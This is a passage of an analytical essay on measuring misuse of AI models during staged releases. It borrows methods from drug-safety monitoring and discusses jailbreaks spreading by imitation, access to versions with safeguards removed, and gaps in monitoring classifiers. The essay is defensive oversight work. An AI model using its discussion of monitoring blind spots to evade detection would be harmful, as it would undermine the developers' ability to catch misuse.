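In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release on 13 October. It covered developers, businesses and consumers with a paid subscription. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) noted that Google was also adding hundreds of partners to Fairwind.

Thirteen days is very short for detecting misuse. If the median delay were six months, as in the earlier example, and everyone joined on the first day, only about 5% of eventual cases would surface in that time. With a median delay of one month, about 26% would. The Argon preview also gave almost no opportunity to observe biological misuse, since Fairwind's partners were there to do security work. Google's evidence on biology came from outside testers, who unlocked less than 1% of the biological sub-tasks they tried.

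### Putting r into the formula

The relative misuse rate, r, is the misuse rate among admitted users divided by the rate expected among later users. If p now stands for the misuse rate among later users, the chance that an admitted account produces a case that the developer finds is p × r × s × f. The upper limit on p is therefore 3/(n × s × f × r).

Suppose the vetted accounts in the running example misuse the model a tenth as often as later accounts will, so r is 0.1. The limit then rises from 0.2% to 2%, which is 200,000 misusing accounts among 10 million and about 67 times the uncorrected limit of 0.03%. If one later account in 10,000 would misuse the model, the developer's chance of finding at least one case in the first stage falls from 14% to 1.5%.

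The next table keeps s at 0.3 and f at 0.5.

| r | Upper limit with 10,000 clean accounts | Misusing accounts among 10 million | Clean accounts needed for a limit of 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20,000 | 67,000 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 200,000 | 670,000 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 2 million | 6.7 million |
| 0.001 | No limit | Up to all 10 million | 67 million |

In the last row, the formula gives 200%, so the record rules out nothing. The developer would need more clean accounts in the first stage than it ever plans to admit. If r were zero, the first stage would be clean whatever the later rate, and admitting more users would not help.

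A stage as short as the two previews raises the limit. With 10,000 accounts, r at 0.1 and s at 0.3, a 13-day stage would give a limit of about 4% if the median delay were one month and about 20% if it were six months.

These figures depend on a value of r that the developer usually has to assume. To measure r, it would need to know the misuse rate among the people it excluded, which would make the formula unnecessary. The best substitute is probably a comparison from an earlier model. If a developer confirmed 30 cases of misuse among 100,000 public accounts and 3 among 100,000 vetted ones, that would suggest an r of 0.1, but with only three vetted cases, values from about 0.02 to 0.3 are plausible. The limit in the running example could then be between about 0.6% and 10%. The comparison is also misleading if the two groups had different monitoring or safeguards.

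A cautious developer should use the lowest plausible r, because a lower r raises the limit. If the vetted accounts had no cases on the earlier model, the lowest plausible r is zero. The developer therefore learns less from its trusted customers' good behavior when their past record is better.

The value of r also depends on the kind of misuse. A check on a company's ethical record should keep out a fraud ring, but it does much less to stop an employee of a respectable bank from stealing from the bank. For a few kinds of misuse, r might exceed 1. Professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, are far better at hacking than most people. If one of them turned criminal, a model without guardrails would be more useful to him than to almost anyone else.

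A developer can raise the average r by admitting some ordinary applicants. If 500 of the 10,000 accounts went to people chosen at random from the waiting list, with an r of 1, and the rest stayed at 0.1, the limit would fall from 2% to about 1.4%. Those 500 accounts would supply about a third of the evidence. This is sensible for a feature whose misuse would be a nuisance, but access to a model that can break into hospital computer systems is restricted to keep strangers from using it.

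### Misusers wait, behave and copy

The formula treats r as fixed, but it can change, partly because people who intend to misuse a model can wait for a wider release. OpenAI said at the start of its preview that it hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely within weeks, and Google promised Argon to the public "as soon as possible". A criminal who wanted either model had little reason to risk a false application or a stolen login when he could soon buy a subscription. Announcing the next stage in advance therefore probably reduces the misuse seen in the current one.

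People also behave better when they are being watched. A security engineer whose employer logs every request might never misuse a model at work, but use the same model from a personal account to read a former partner's email. A vetted group's r therefore reflects supervision as well as character, and loosening supervision could raise the group's misuse rate even if nobody new is admitted. Disguising misuse lowers s rather than r.

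Copying can make the rate of misuse jump. Suppose each person who succeeds in misusing a model inspires an average of R others to do the same. If R is 0.5, each original misuser eventually leads to an average of two misusers, including the original. If R is 0.9, the average is ten. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until the developer blocks the method or nobody is left to copy it.

A small first stage may barely show misuse spreading by imitation, because most potential imitators have no access. Suppose somebody posts a working jailbreak on a forum, and with 10 million accounts open it would attract two imitators for every person who used it (R = 2). With 10,000 accounts open, only one in 1,000 of those imitators can try it, so R is about 0.002 and the jailbreak barely spreads. The developer could measure the rate of original misuse perfectly and still be unprepared for the imitation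 that follows the wider release.

A developer can at least practise responding to jailbreaks during a limited release. OpenAI has a process for reproducing newly discovered jailbreaks, fixing them and testing the models again. Far fewer people will have time to copy a jailbreak if the fix takes an hour than if it takes three weeks. A developer can measure that delay using jailbreaks from hired testers, so a small group of users is enough and no real misuse is needed. In the report that accompanied the public release, OpenAI said its safeguards focus on making malicious use at scale harder. This seems like a sensible aim when a single success can spread, although it offers less protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

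### Different safeguards make different products

Google's defenders used Argon without guardrails against hacking, while the public got a version with them. The first stage could show what careful professionals do with an unrestricted model. It could not test how well the guardrails would hold up against people nobody had vetted, which the safety of the public release depended on.

Suppose that one vetted account in 100,000 asks for help with a criminal break-in, and the model always helps because it has no guardrails. Among public accounts, one in 1,000 asks, but guardrails block 99% of them. The rate of assistance is then one in 100,000 in both groups, and r is 1. If the guardrails block only 90%, the public rate is one in 10,000 and r is 0.1. So r depends on guardrails that were not in use during the first stage, and even a perfect record among the vetted accounts would not help the developer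 tell which value is right.

OpenAI's preview matched its public release more closely, because partners could use the models with their safeguards on. But *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. A developer that offers both should count the accounts on each version separately, since a clean record on the relaxed version is not evidence that the standard safeguards work.

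Both companies also intended to adjust their safeguards in response to feedback from the first users. This improves the product, but feedback from vetted users favors looser safeguards, because people complain when a model refuses legitimate work and hardly ever report that it was too helpful. OpenAI said that feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocks and delays. If a developer does this by raising the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer, more harmful answers will get through as well. The developer would then release a more permissive version than the one with the clean record, so it should at least repeat its red teaming on the final version.

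### What vetted users can still reveal

Honest users are good at finding out what a model is capable of. Wiz, a cloud security company, used Argon to find a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier leading models had missed it. A criminal with the same model and similar skill could presumably have found the flaw too, so the discovery is evidence of danger even though Wiz meant well. A lack of such discoveries is weaker evidence of safety, because defenders may never ask the model to turn a flaw into a working attack, and criminals may combine the model with tools that defenders don't use.

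Vetted users are also the best people to show how often safeguards block legitimate work, since nearly every block they encounter is a false alarm. If they send 20,000 requests and the safeguards block 400, the developer can estimate the rate at 2%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger if most of the requests came from a few organisations. The rate will probably be lower among the public, because security professionals do far more work that resembles an attack than most people do. Users must have the safeguards switched on to measure this rate, which is why Google's defenders could not have reported how often the hacking guardrails blocked legitimate work.

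A restricted stage can also show whether outsiders steal accounts. Vetting the organisations does not screen the thieves, so a trusted group's low r gives little reassurance about theft and does little to distort the estimate of it. If anything, thieves may try harder to get into an account without guardrails than into an ordinary one. If none of 650 organisations lost control of an account during a stage, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.5% of organisations, before correcting for thefts that went unnoticed or had not yet come to light.

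Sharing is harder to define, because an employee who lends a login to a contractor may mean no harm. But it still lets someone the developer never checked use the model. Fairwind's requirement that partners track employee use could help. A developer could compare each partner's list of authorised staff with the devices and locations used to log in, and ask about any that don't match.

Finally, a developer can test whether its access limits hold without waiting for anyone to break them. Testers could try to log in as an employee who left last month, reach a function that their account should not have, or use a partner's key from an unrelated company. As with planted cases of misuse, about 300 failed attempts in a row would show that at most 1% of similar attempts succeed. Running that many tests is manageable and requires no additional users.

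## Following the people who have access

The formula for the upper limit now contains three numbers, s, f and r, that a developer mostly has to guess. The developer can measure some of them by checking on everyone who has access, whether or not anything seems wrong, instead of waiting for flags and tips. Drug researchers have done this for decades. It is expensive for them, partly because they first have to assemble a list of people to follow, but an AI developer that runs its own model already has a list of everyone with access.

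### Asking about every early patient

In England, prescription-event monitoring begins as soon as a new drug goes on sale. An NHS office that processes prescriptions from all over the country passes the details to the Drug Safety Research Unit, an independent charity. The unit identifies the first patients to receive the drug, usually about 10,000, and posts a questionnaire to each patient's family doctor. The doctor lists every significant event in the patient's notes over the first 6 to 12 months of treatment, such as a new diagnosis, a referral or a hospital admission.

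The doctor doesn't have to suspect the drug to list an event, which removes several of the usual reasons for not reporting, such as fear of looking foolish. A doctor who would never blame a blood-pressure pill for a broken wrist will still list the injury, and the researchers may notice that many patients on the pill are falling.

The unit's first 109 studies had a median of 11,680 patients. Doctors returned about half of the standard questionnaires, and a median of 64% of a longer version that they were paid to complete. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (Torre, Cary and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 studies of this general kind from 26 countries. One of those studies followed 9,798 people who had received a vaccine against Japanese encephalitis, and found adverse events at several times the rate that the national reporting system had recorded.

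The missing questionnaires could bias the results in either direction. Some doctors may reply mainly about patients who are doing well on the drug, and others mainly about those who had trouble. The method also has no comparison group, so it can't easily show whether 50 broken wrists among 10,000 patients is more than usual.

Researchers can go back to the same list years later, as they did with the epilepsy drug vigabatrin, which can permanently narrow a patient's field of vision. *Interim report on the incidence of visual field defects* (Wilton, 1999) describes a second questionnaire covering 7,228 patients from the original study who had taken the drug for at least six months. Doctors returned 94% of the forms, but only three-quarters of those contained clinical data. Early results included ten confirmed cases of visual field defects that vigabatrin had probably or possibly caused. That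 is a rate of 2.0 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0.4 per 1,000 in the original study.

Even the higher figure was far too low. In the same year, the best estimate from New Zealand's drug regulator, Medsafe (1999), was that about 30% of patients were affected, mostly without symptoms. Wilton was still following up 77 possible cases among 4,762 surviving patients, but if every one had been confirmed, the rate would have been only 1.6%. People often don't notice that they are losing the edges of their vision, so doctors had nothing in the notes to report, and finding the other cases required an eye test.

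### Reviewing accounts at random

An AI developer can do something similar by reviewing a random sample of accounts on a schedule, whether or not anything has flagged them. Before the release, the developer decides how many accounts to review, when to review them, and what to record. It might review each sampled account one, three and six months after the account joined. Each time, the reviewer goes through the account's activity and records on a standard form what the user was doing, which functions they used, whether any request met the definition of an attempt, whether the model helped, and anything else that looked odd. Reviewers shouldn't know which accounts the classifiers have flagged, because knowing would influence what they find.

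The developer can follow users through its own logs, so it doesn't need them to return a form. The exceptions are customers whose contracts stop it from keeping or reading their conversations. The developer should report these accounts as unreviewed instead of replacing them with accounts that are easier to read.

A random review is a poor way to find very rare misuse. If reviewers find nothing in 1,000 accounts, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 0.3%, ten times the limit from 10,000 perfectly monitored accounts. The review is much more useful for measuring what the classifiers miss. Suppose the classifiers have flagged 100 of the 10,000 accounts for attempted misuse, all correctly. Reviewers then examine 1,000 of the 9,900 unflagged accounts and find five more with attempts. That implies about 50 among all the unflagged accounts, so the classifiers caught about 100 out of 150, a detection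 sensitivity of 67%. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 86%. Unlike capture–recapture, this method doesn't need two independent sources, but the reviewers must be able to recognise an attempt.

The developer can also review a larger share of risky accounts, as long as it weights the results to correct for this. If it reviews half of the accounts that use the hacking functions and 2% of the rest, each reviewed account represents two accounts in the first group and 50 in the second.

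Like the doctors who treated patients with vigabatrin, reviewers can record only what is visible to them, and they see only the logs. A program that copies saved passwords may look like a backup tool, and a reviewer might have to run it to find out what it does. Reviewers also can't see what the user does with the model's answers elsewhere. At half an hour per account, one person would need about three months to review 1,000 accounts.

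### Measuring use without reading everything

Most people in a random sample have done nothing wrong, and they may have asked the model about a divorce or a lump in their breast. A developer needs a better reason to read their conversations than to read those from a flagged account.

A developer can learn a good deal about how people use a model without reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool in which AI models analyse conversations and report overall patterns, so that human reviewers need not read the originals. It was used on a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro users. The most common uses were coding, writing and research, and conversations in Japanese discussed care of the elderly more often than usual. In a staged release, a tool like this could help measure exposure by showing how much of the use involved functions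 that could do harm. It is less suited to finding a single fraudster, because a report detailed enough to identify him could also identify someone who had asked about a medical worry, such as a lump.

Another way to protect privacy is to score only the model's side of the conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends this for detecting psychological risks in chatbot conversations. It would also suit counting how often the model gives harmful help, since that help is in its replies. It would work less well for counting attempts to get such help, because a reply that only declines may not show what the user wanted.

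*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also suggests testing the detector on synthetic conversations and outside datasets, so that staff don't routinely read real ones. It warns that the detector's probabilities may not hold for real traffic. Planted test cases have the same weakness. The paper also says nobody should use a detection to judge a particular user. A developer can follow that advice when estimating a rate, but deciding whom to ban requires judging particular users.

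A reasonable compromise would be to score the whole sample automatically and have people read only the accounts with high scores, plus a small random share of the others with names removed. Without that random share, the developer would again not know what the automatic scoring misses. The developer should also tell customers about the reviews before they accept early access. Some will decline, and the developer should count them, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

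### No blood, no drug

Doctors can ignore the questionnaire in prescription-event monitoring, but under a compulsory registry, a patient who misses a check doesn't get the drug. The American registry for natalizumab works partly in this way. The best-known example is the monitoring of clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other drugs. Clozapine can cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias* recounts that nine deaths from agranulocytosis were reported in Finland in 1975, and that Britain, where the drug had been withdrawn, licensed it again in 1989 with compulsory blood tests.

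British patients on clozapine have a test every week for the first 18 weeks, every two weeks for the rest of the first year, and every four weeks after that. A green result means they can continue treatment, amber means they need more frequent tests, and red means they must stop. *Clozapine and all-cause mortality in treatment-resistant schizophrenia* explains that under one of the British schemes, a doctor may prescribe the drug only within ten days of a green result. Patients with two red results in a row go on a list shared by all three British suppliers, and normally can't have clozapine again.

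The United States introduced a similar registry in 1990, and it had covered 99,502 patients by the end of 1994. *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* reports 382 cases of agranulocytosis and 12 deaths, compared with the 995 cases and 149 deaths expected from experience before the registry. About 97% of the treatment systems followed the rules well. The check before treatment turned away 28 patients, 15 of whom were cleared once more information arrived.

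The expected figures came from earlier research, so some of the difference may reflect different patients or an early estimate that was too high. This objection applies less to the share of cases that ended in death, which was expected to be 15% but was 3%. At 15%, the 382 actual cases would have led to 57 deaths instead of 12. Early detection is a plausible reason for much of that difference, because a doctor who sees white cells falling can stop the drug before an infection takes hold.

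The registry supplies an almost complete list of patients, their start dates, and regular measurements of one harm. So n is known, s is high for that harm, and f is easy to calculate. But the registry may record little about other harms. *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed* (de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui-Furukori, 2026) cites a company study of 196 Americans who died in 1991–1993 while taking clozapine or within two weeks of stopping. Three died from severe loss of white blood cells and 24 by suicide.

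Checks also keep people away from a useful drug. de Leon and colleagues argue that putting another 10,000 Japanese patients on clozapine could prevent about 400 suicides while causing about one death from agranulocytosis. The first figure assumes that clozapine prevents 80% of suicides. The second is based on Japan's record under some of the strictest monitoring in the world, so it can't show how many patients would die with less monitoring. The argument is still strong, because the benefit would be large even if the death rate were many times higher.

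The FDA (2025) ended the compulsory American programme in June 2025. It concluded that doctors now understood the risk, and patients and carers had told it that the rules sometimes blocked treatment. It still recommends the blood tests. Britain has kept its compulsory services, which, according to *ACKR1/Duffy-null genotype testing for clozapine*, limit supply to registered pharmacies.

### Access that lapses

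For an AI model, the equivalent of a compulsory registry is access that expires unless the customer renews it. A developer could verify the identity of each organisation and each named user, then grant access for 30 days at a time. To renew, the organisation would confirm who still works there, say what they are using the model for, and report any suspected misuse or lost logins. If it didn't do this, its access would end automatically. Google's Fairwind Program already has part of this arrangement, since it requires partners to track how employees use its models.

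A criminal can easily lie in a use report, so the developer should take its measurements from its own logs and use the reports for what the logs don't record, such as whether an employee has left. The developer can also compare the two and ask about discrepancies, such as when a customer reports checking its own software for flaws but the logs show it scanning a hospital's network.

Patients on clozapine are tested less often over time because the risk is highest in the first few months. Nobody has shown that misuse follows the same pattern, and the drone developers described earlier did ordinary freelance work for months before they began on weapons. Until a developer has data on when misuse tends to begin, it has little reason to check older accounts less often.

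Developers could also share a list of people they have banned for confirmed misuse, as the British clozapine suppliers share theirs, making it harder for a banned user to move to a competitor. But a shared list also spreads mistakes. Some healthy people naturally have low white-cell counts, and strict limits have kept such patients off clozapine. Similarly, an honest researcher with no employer and few documents could be wrongly refused access. The developer should let people appeal and record how many applicants give up, since a registry that drives away honest users changes r as well as the number of users.

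If 10 of 200 organisations don't renew their access, their exposure ends on the day it lapses. But they may have left because they expected awkward questions about how they used the model, so the developer should review their logs before counting them as free of misuse.

### A trial built around one feared harm

Both designs so far follow people without a comparison group. A company that knows which rare harm it is worried about can run a trial large enough to look for that harm directly. Merck did this with RotaTeq, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in babies. A competitor had withdrawn its own rotavirus vaccine in 1999 because it caused intussusception, the bowel disorder mentioned earlier.

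*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how the company designed its trial, REST. Researchers at more than 500 sites in 11 countries randomly gave babies either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. The babies had their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, when intussusception is naturally uncommon, so that any extra cases would stand out.

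The staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and then every six weeks until a year after the first dose. A computer or manual tracking system reminded the staff when an early contact was about a day late. Sites had to report a possible case within 24 hours. A committee that didn't know which babies had received the vaccine decided whether each case was real. A separate safety board then learned which group the baby was in and marked the case on a chart. The researchers completed safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the babies.

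The board used two rules that the company had set in advance:

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | At any time, the lower end of the 95% range for the relative risk is above 1 | The board can recommend stopping the trial |
| Completion | After at least 60,000 babies, the upper end of the 95% range is 10 or less | Enrolment ends |

By the usual exact calculation, it would take at least six cases in the vaccine group, with none in the placebo group, to trigger the danger rule. The board applied the rule both to the 42 days after a dose and to the first seven days, when the earlier vaccine had been most dangerous. If the results from 60,000 babies did not satisfy the completion rule, the company would add 10,000 babies at a time, up to a total of 100,000.

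The upper limit of 10 was stricter than it sounds because Heyse and colleagues expected only about eight cases among 60,000 babies. With eight cases, the vaccine could pass only if no more than four were in vaccinated babies. In simulations, a safe vaccine passed 94% of the time and set off a false alarm the other 6%. A vaccine with the same pattern of risk as the withdrawn one triggered the danger rule 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which earlier study supplied the pattern.

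The results from the first 60,000 babies did not meet the rule for completing the trial, so the company enrolled another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases within 42 days of a dose among 34,035 vaccinated babies and five among 34,003 given the placebo. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's design, was 1.6, with a range of 0.4 to 6.4. Over the whole year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

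The trial gave good evidence that RotaTeq was safer than its predecessor, but it was too small to show that the vaccine never caused intussusception. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) later examined 507,874 first doses and found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 babies. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused an average of half an extra case in REST, compared with three or four at the withdrawn vaccine's rate of about 1 in 10,000.

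Enrolling babies in groups let the company finish the trial with about 70,000, where a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. But it also meant the company couldn't know in advance how long the trial would last or what it would cost, which made it harder to decide when to invest in factories.

An AI developer can design a stage around one feared misuse, such as the model writing working ransomware for a criminal. Suppose the developer wants an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 accounts, and its monitoring has an s of 0.8 and an f of 0.9. If r is 1, it needs about 42,000 accounts with no detected cases. If it finds one case, it could continue to about 66,000 accounts instead of abandoning the stage, though it would have to adjust the final limit for having checked the results more than once. It should also copy the trial's committee by having people who don't know which model an account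 used decide whether each event is a case.

Most of REST's precision came from routine work such as phoning families on the right day. A developer could learn more from following up every account properly than from doubling the size of its stage. A stage built to find ransomware may miss a new kind of fraud, so it supplements the random review but can't replace it.

### Access now or later

A developer can randomly choose who gets access first. A staged release makes some people wait anyway, so drawing lots adds little delay overall, and it creates two groups that should differ only by chance. The developer can't use a placebo, as REST could for half of its babies, because customers would notice a fake AI model.

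Health authorities in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi used this method in 2019 to introduce RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine. An earlier trial had found unexplained increases in meningitis and cerebral malaria among vaccinated children, and possibly in deaths among vaccinated girls. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how the authorities divided the pilot regions into 158 areas and randomly assigned each to receive the vaccine early or later. By April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose.

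Within each of the two sets of areas, the researchers divided the hospital cases among children of the right age for the vaccine by the cases among children who were too old or too young. They compared these ratios rather than the raw case counts because some hospitals diagnose more patients than others. A hospital that is unusually good at finding meningitis finds more of it in both age groups, so the effect on the ratio largely cancels out.

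Severe malaria fell by 32% where children could get the vaccine. Meningitis was 0.63 times as common there (range 0.22 to 1.79), and cerebral malaria was 1.03 times as common (range 0.61 to 1.74). Hospital admissions for conditions that the vaccine shouldn't affect were 1.04 times as common, which is reassuring. The vaccine's effect on deaths was about the same for girls and boys.

Only 73% to 79% of children in the early areas had received a first dose, and some children in the other areas may have received one too. Both would make a real danger look smaller. Asante and colleagues allowed for this and concluded that the results for meningitis and girls' deaths were inconsistent with the earlier signals, but they could not rule out the earlier signal for cerebral malaria.

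Voluntary reports could not have settled these questions. Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme*, point out that children in the later areas received no vaccine at most of the ages when RTS,S was due. If a child there got meningitis, nobody would report it as a possible vaccine reaction. The same illness in an early area might well be reported, which would make a harmless vaccine look dangerous. The hospital and community monitoring that avoided this problem required substantial staff and money over several years.

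### A worked example with 10,000 accounts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 eligible accounts that already use its older model. It gives the new model to 5,000 of them, chosen at random, now and to the rest in three months. All the accounts keep access to the older model. The developer runs the same detection tools on both models and counts the accounts used to attempt misuse with either.

If 0.5% of accounts would attempt misuse in three months with the older model alone, the later group should have about 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, using a two-sided 5% test, the developer needs about 4,700 accounts in each group, so 5,000 is just enough. Here are two possible results:

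| Accounts that attempt misuse | Later group | Early group, if misuse only moved | Early group, if misuse doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the older model only | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| With the new model | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

A developer that looked only at the new model would count 20 misusers in the first case and 40 in the second, and might attribute all of them to the model. The comparison shows no increase in the first case, because people who would have misused the older model switched to the new one. In the second case, the new model led to about 25 extra misusers, with a plausible range of 8 to 42. The other 15 or so had probably switched from the older model.

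Misuse that has only moved from an older model to the new one can still do more harm, because the new model may write a better attack. The developer should therefore also compare how often each group got useful help and how serious the results were. Some of the apparently new misusers may have come from a competitor's model, which the developer can't see, so the increase it measures on its own models may be larger than the overall increase in misuse.

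The later group can distort the result too. Some of its members may postpone an attempt until they get the better model, which would make the new model seem to add more misuse than it does. Others may borrow a login from the early group, which would make it seem to add less. Assigning whole organisations instead of single accounts reduces borrowing, but it makes groups of the same size less informative. With 50 accounts in each organisation and a ρ of 0.1, the developer would need about 28,000 accounts per group instead of 4,700.

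Low uptake has a similar effect. If only three-quarters of the early group try the new model and the rest behave as before, a doubling looks like a 75% increase, and each group needs about 7,600 accounts. Weak monitoring also raises the number of accounts needed. If the tools find 30% of attempts in both groups, the ratio stays correct, but each group needs about 15,700 accounts for the same chance of detecting a doubling.

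If the tools work better on one model than the other, the ratio will be wrong. A detector tuned on the older model's replies might misjudge replies in the new model's style, so the developer should test it on both. The developer can also use the malaria researchers' check and compare the groups on something the new model shouldn't affect, such as how many accounts paid with stolen cards before the release. A large difference would suggest a fault in the assignment or the records.

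This design intrudes relatively little on privacy, because the developer needs only totals for each group and can get most of them from automatic scoring. But if all 10,000 accounts belong to vetted organisations, the developer still has to guess r for everyone else.

It also works only for fairly common misuse. If one account in 10,000 attempts a particular kind of misuse during the three months, detecting a doubling of that rate requires about 235,000 accounts in each group.

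## Looking for misuse outside the developer's own records

A developer can follow its customers closely and still know little about their victims, or about people who use the model through somebody else's account. Drug regulators have the same problem with medicines that people take to get high. The person who abuses a painkiller is often someone other than the patient, such as a teenager who found the tablets in a bathroom cabinet or a stranger who bought them on the street. Studies of patients don't include these people. Because they also have good reason to hide what they are doing, drug abuse is a closer parallel to AI misuse than ordinary side effects are.

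### Tramadol, a painkiller released on condition

American law places drugs that people are likely to abuse on a list of controlled substances, which restricts how doctors prescribe them. The opioid painkiller tramadol was not on the list when it went on sale in April 1995 under the brand name Ultram. Expert advisers thought the risk of abuse was low and worried that doctors would leave pain untreated if the drug were controlled. They advised against controlling it on the condition that an independent committee run a monitoring programme to detect unexpectedly high abuse.

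The manufacturer paid for the programme. The committee combined spontaneous reports with regular questions to a network of drug-abuse specialists, and divided the number of cases by an estimate of the number of patients (Cicero, Adams and colleagues, 1999, *A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse*). The monthly rate peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients during the first 18 months, when people seemed to be experimenting with the drug, and later fell below one. About 97% of the cases involved people with a history of substance abuse.

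Woody, Senay and colleagues (2003) report in *An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram* that the manufacturer received 681 reports of possible abuse, dependence or withdrawal over 13 quarters. The committee received another 242, partly by asking 255 researchers and treatment professionals. This extra effort found more cases of abuse and dependence, but not of withdrawal. One possible reason is that patients are more likely to tell their doctors about feeling ill after stopping a painkiller than about crushing and snorting it.

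The committee also studied ordinary patients and found a much higher rate of possible abuse. In *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone*, Adams, Breiner and colleagues (2006) enrolled 11,352 people with chronic pain and interviewed them up to nine times in a year. Using an index of behaviour such as raising the dose without a doctor's approval, they classified 2.7% of tramadol users as possible abusers at least once, or 2,700 per 100,000. The reported monthly rate of under one per 100,000 would add up to fewer than 12 per 100,000 over a year.

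Neither figure is the true rate of abuse. The index also picked out 2.5% of people taking anti-inflammatory drugs, which hardly anyone abuses, so most of the 2.7% probably had little to do with tramadol. For hydrocodone, a stronger opioid, the figure was 4.9%. The study also excluded anyone with a current substance-abuse problem, the people most likely to abuse tramadol. The reported rate was too low because it divided the few cases that specialists and doctors happened to hear about by the number of all patients who took the drug.

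In 1998, participants at an FDA meeting recommended also monitoring diversion, the movement of a drug from legal supply into illegal use. Inciardi, Cicero and colleagues (2006) report in *The diversion of ultram®, ultracet®, and generic tramadol HCL* that a national survey of investigators, running by January 2002, found little diversion. The researchers were paid consultants to the manufacturer.

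The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014) nevertheless made tramadol a controlled drug 19 years after its launch. The early figures may still have been right, because abuse may have grown later and the agency also relied on evidence that high doses can produce effects similar to morphine's. But a low rate of abuse in the first three years was not enough to predict how people would use the drug over the next sixteen.

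### RADARS and its several sources

In 2002 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, launched a broader monitoring system called RADARS. Denver's public hospital authority has owned it since 2006, and drug companies pay to use its data. *Trends in Opioid Analgesic Abuse and Mortality in the United States* (Dart, Surratt and colleagues, 2015) calls the system's approach a "mosaic" because it monitors a hidden activity from several directions.

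| Source | What counts as a case | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | A call about someone who took a drug to get high | Anyone who comes to no sudden harm |
| Police and other investigators | A written complaint or report of diversion | People whose dealing nobody investigates |
| Treatment programmes | A new patient who got high on the drug in the past 30 days | People who never seek treatment |
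| Survey of college students | A student who admits non-medical use in the past 30 days | Everyone outside college, and students who lie |
| Website for street prices | A price that somebody paid or heard of | People who get the drug free from friends or relatives |

When several of these sources show the same trend, it is less likely to be the result of a quirk in one of them. Dart and colleagues found that prescription-opioid abuse or diversion rose until about 2010 and had fallen by the end of 2013 in four of the programmes. In the treatment programmes that prescribe methadone, the rate rose from 1.6 per 100,000 people in 2005 to 7.3 in 2010, then fell to 3.5. But in the college survey, the rate rose from 0.14 in 2008 to 0.35 in 2013. Students may have behaved differently, or the survey may have been too small to show the trend.

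Even with more sources, researchers still have to choose a denominator. Iwanicki, Severtson and colleagues (2016), in *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics*, compared ordinary opioid tablets with extended-release ones, which release the drug slowly and often contain more of it. In late 2015, poison centres recorded 4.6 times as many cases per head of population for the ordinary tablets, but 2.8 times as many per prescription for the extended-release tablets, because doctors prescribed those far less often. The population rate shows where most of the harm is, while the prescription rate shows which product people are more likely to abuse when they have it. Similarly, a popular AI model could be involved in most of the fraud in a country even if a specialised one was more dangerous per user account.

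An AI developer could assemble a similar set of sources from bank fraud teams, police investigators and interviews with convicted offenders. It could also track the price of stolen logins. Prices are especially useful during a restricted release because they can reveal demand even when hardly anyone has gained access. If criminals offer $5,000 for a login to the restricted model and $20 for a login to its public predecessor, they presumably expect the new model to do something the older one can't. But a low price wouldn't prove that the model was harmless, since buyers may not yet know what it can do.

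### OxyContin, before and after

In 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was hard to crush and turned into a gel when wet, which made it difficult to snort or inject. *Sustained Reduction of Diversion and Abuse* (Severtson, Ellis and colleagues, 2016) used RADARS to compare the year before the change with the second quarter of 2015.

| Source | OxyContin, per head | OxyContin, per prescription | Other opioids, per head |
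|---|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | −75% | −62% | −33% |
| Police and other investigators | −89% | −86% | −27% |
| Methadone programmes | −83% | −73% | −32% |
| Other treatment programmes | −54% | −35% | −7% |

In the year after the change, the new tablets also sold for about 36% less on the street than the old ones. People had posted online 32 workable recipes for defeating the new design, yet abuse kept falling for five years. This is fairly strong evidence that the new tablet appealed less to people who abused OxyContin.

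The fall in OxyContin cases is much weaker evidence that people stopped abusing opioids. Earlier research had found that many switched to other drugs, and Severtson and colleagues report that abuse of other prescription opioids rose at first. The other opioids are therefore a poor comparison group, because anyone who switched lowered the OxyContin figure and raised theirs. Some people probably moved to heroin. Dart and colleagues found that heroin cases at poison centres had been rising since 2006 and seemed to accelerate in late 2010, just as OxyContin cases fell. Heroin deaths were flat until 2010 and then rose every year through 2013. The timing fits a switch to heroin, but the new tablet can't have been the only cause of the rise in heroin cases, which began years earlier.

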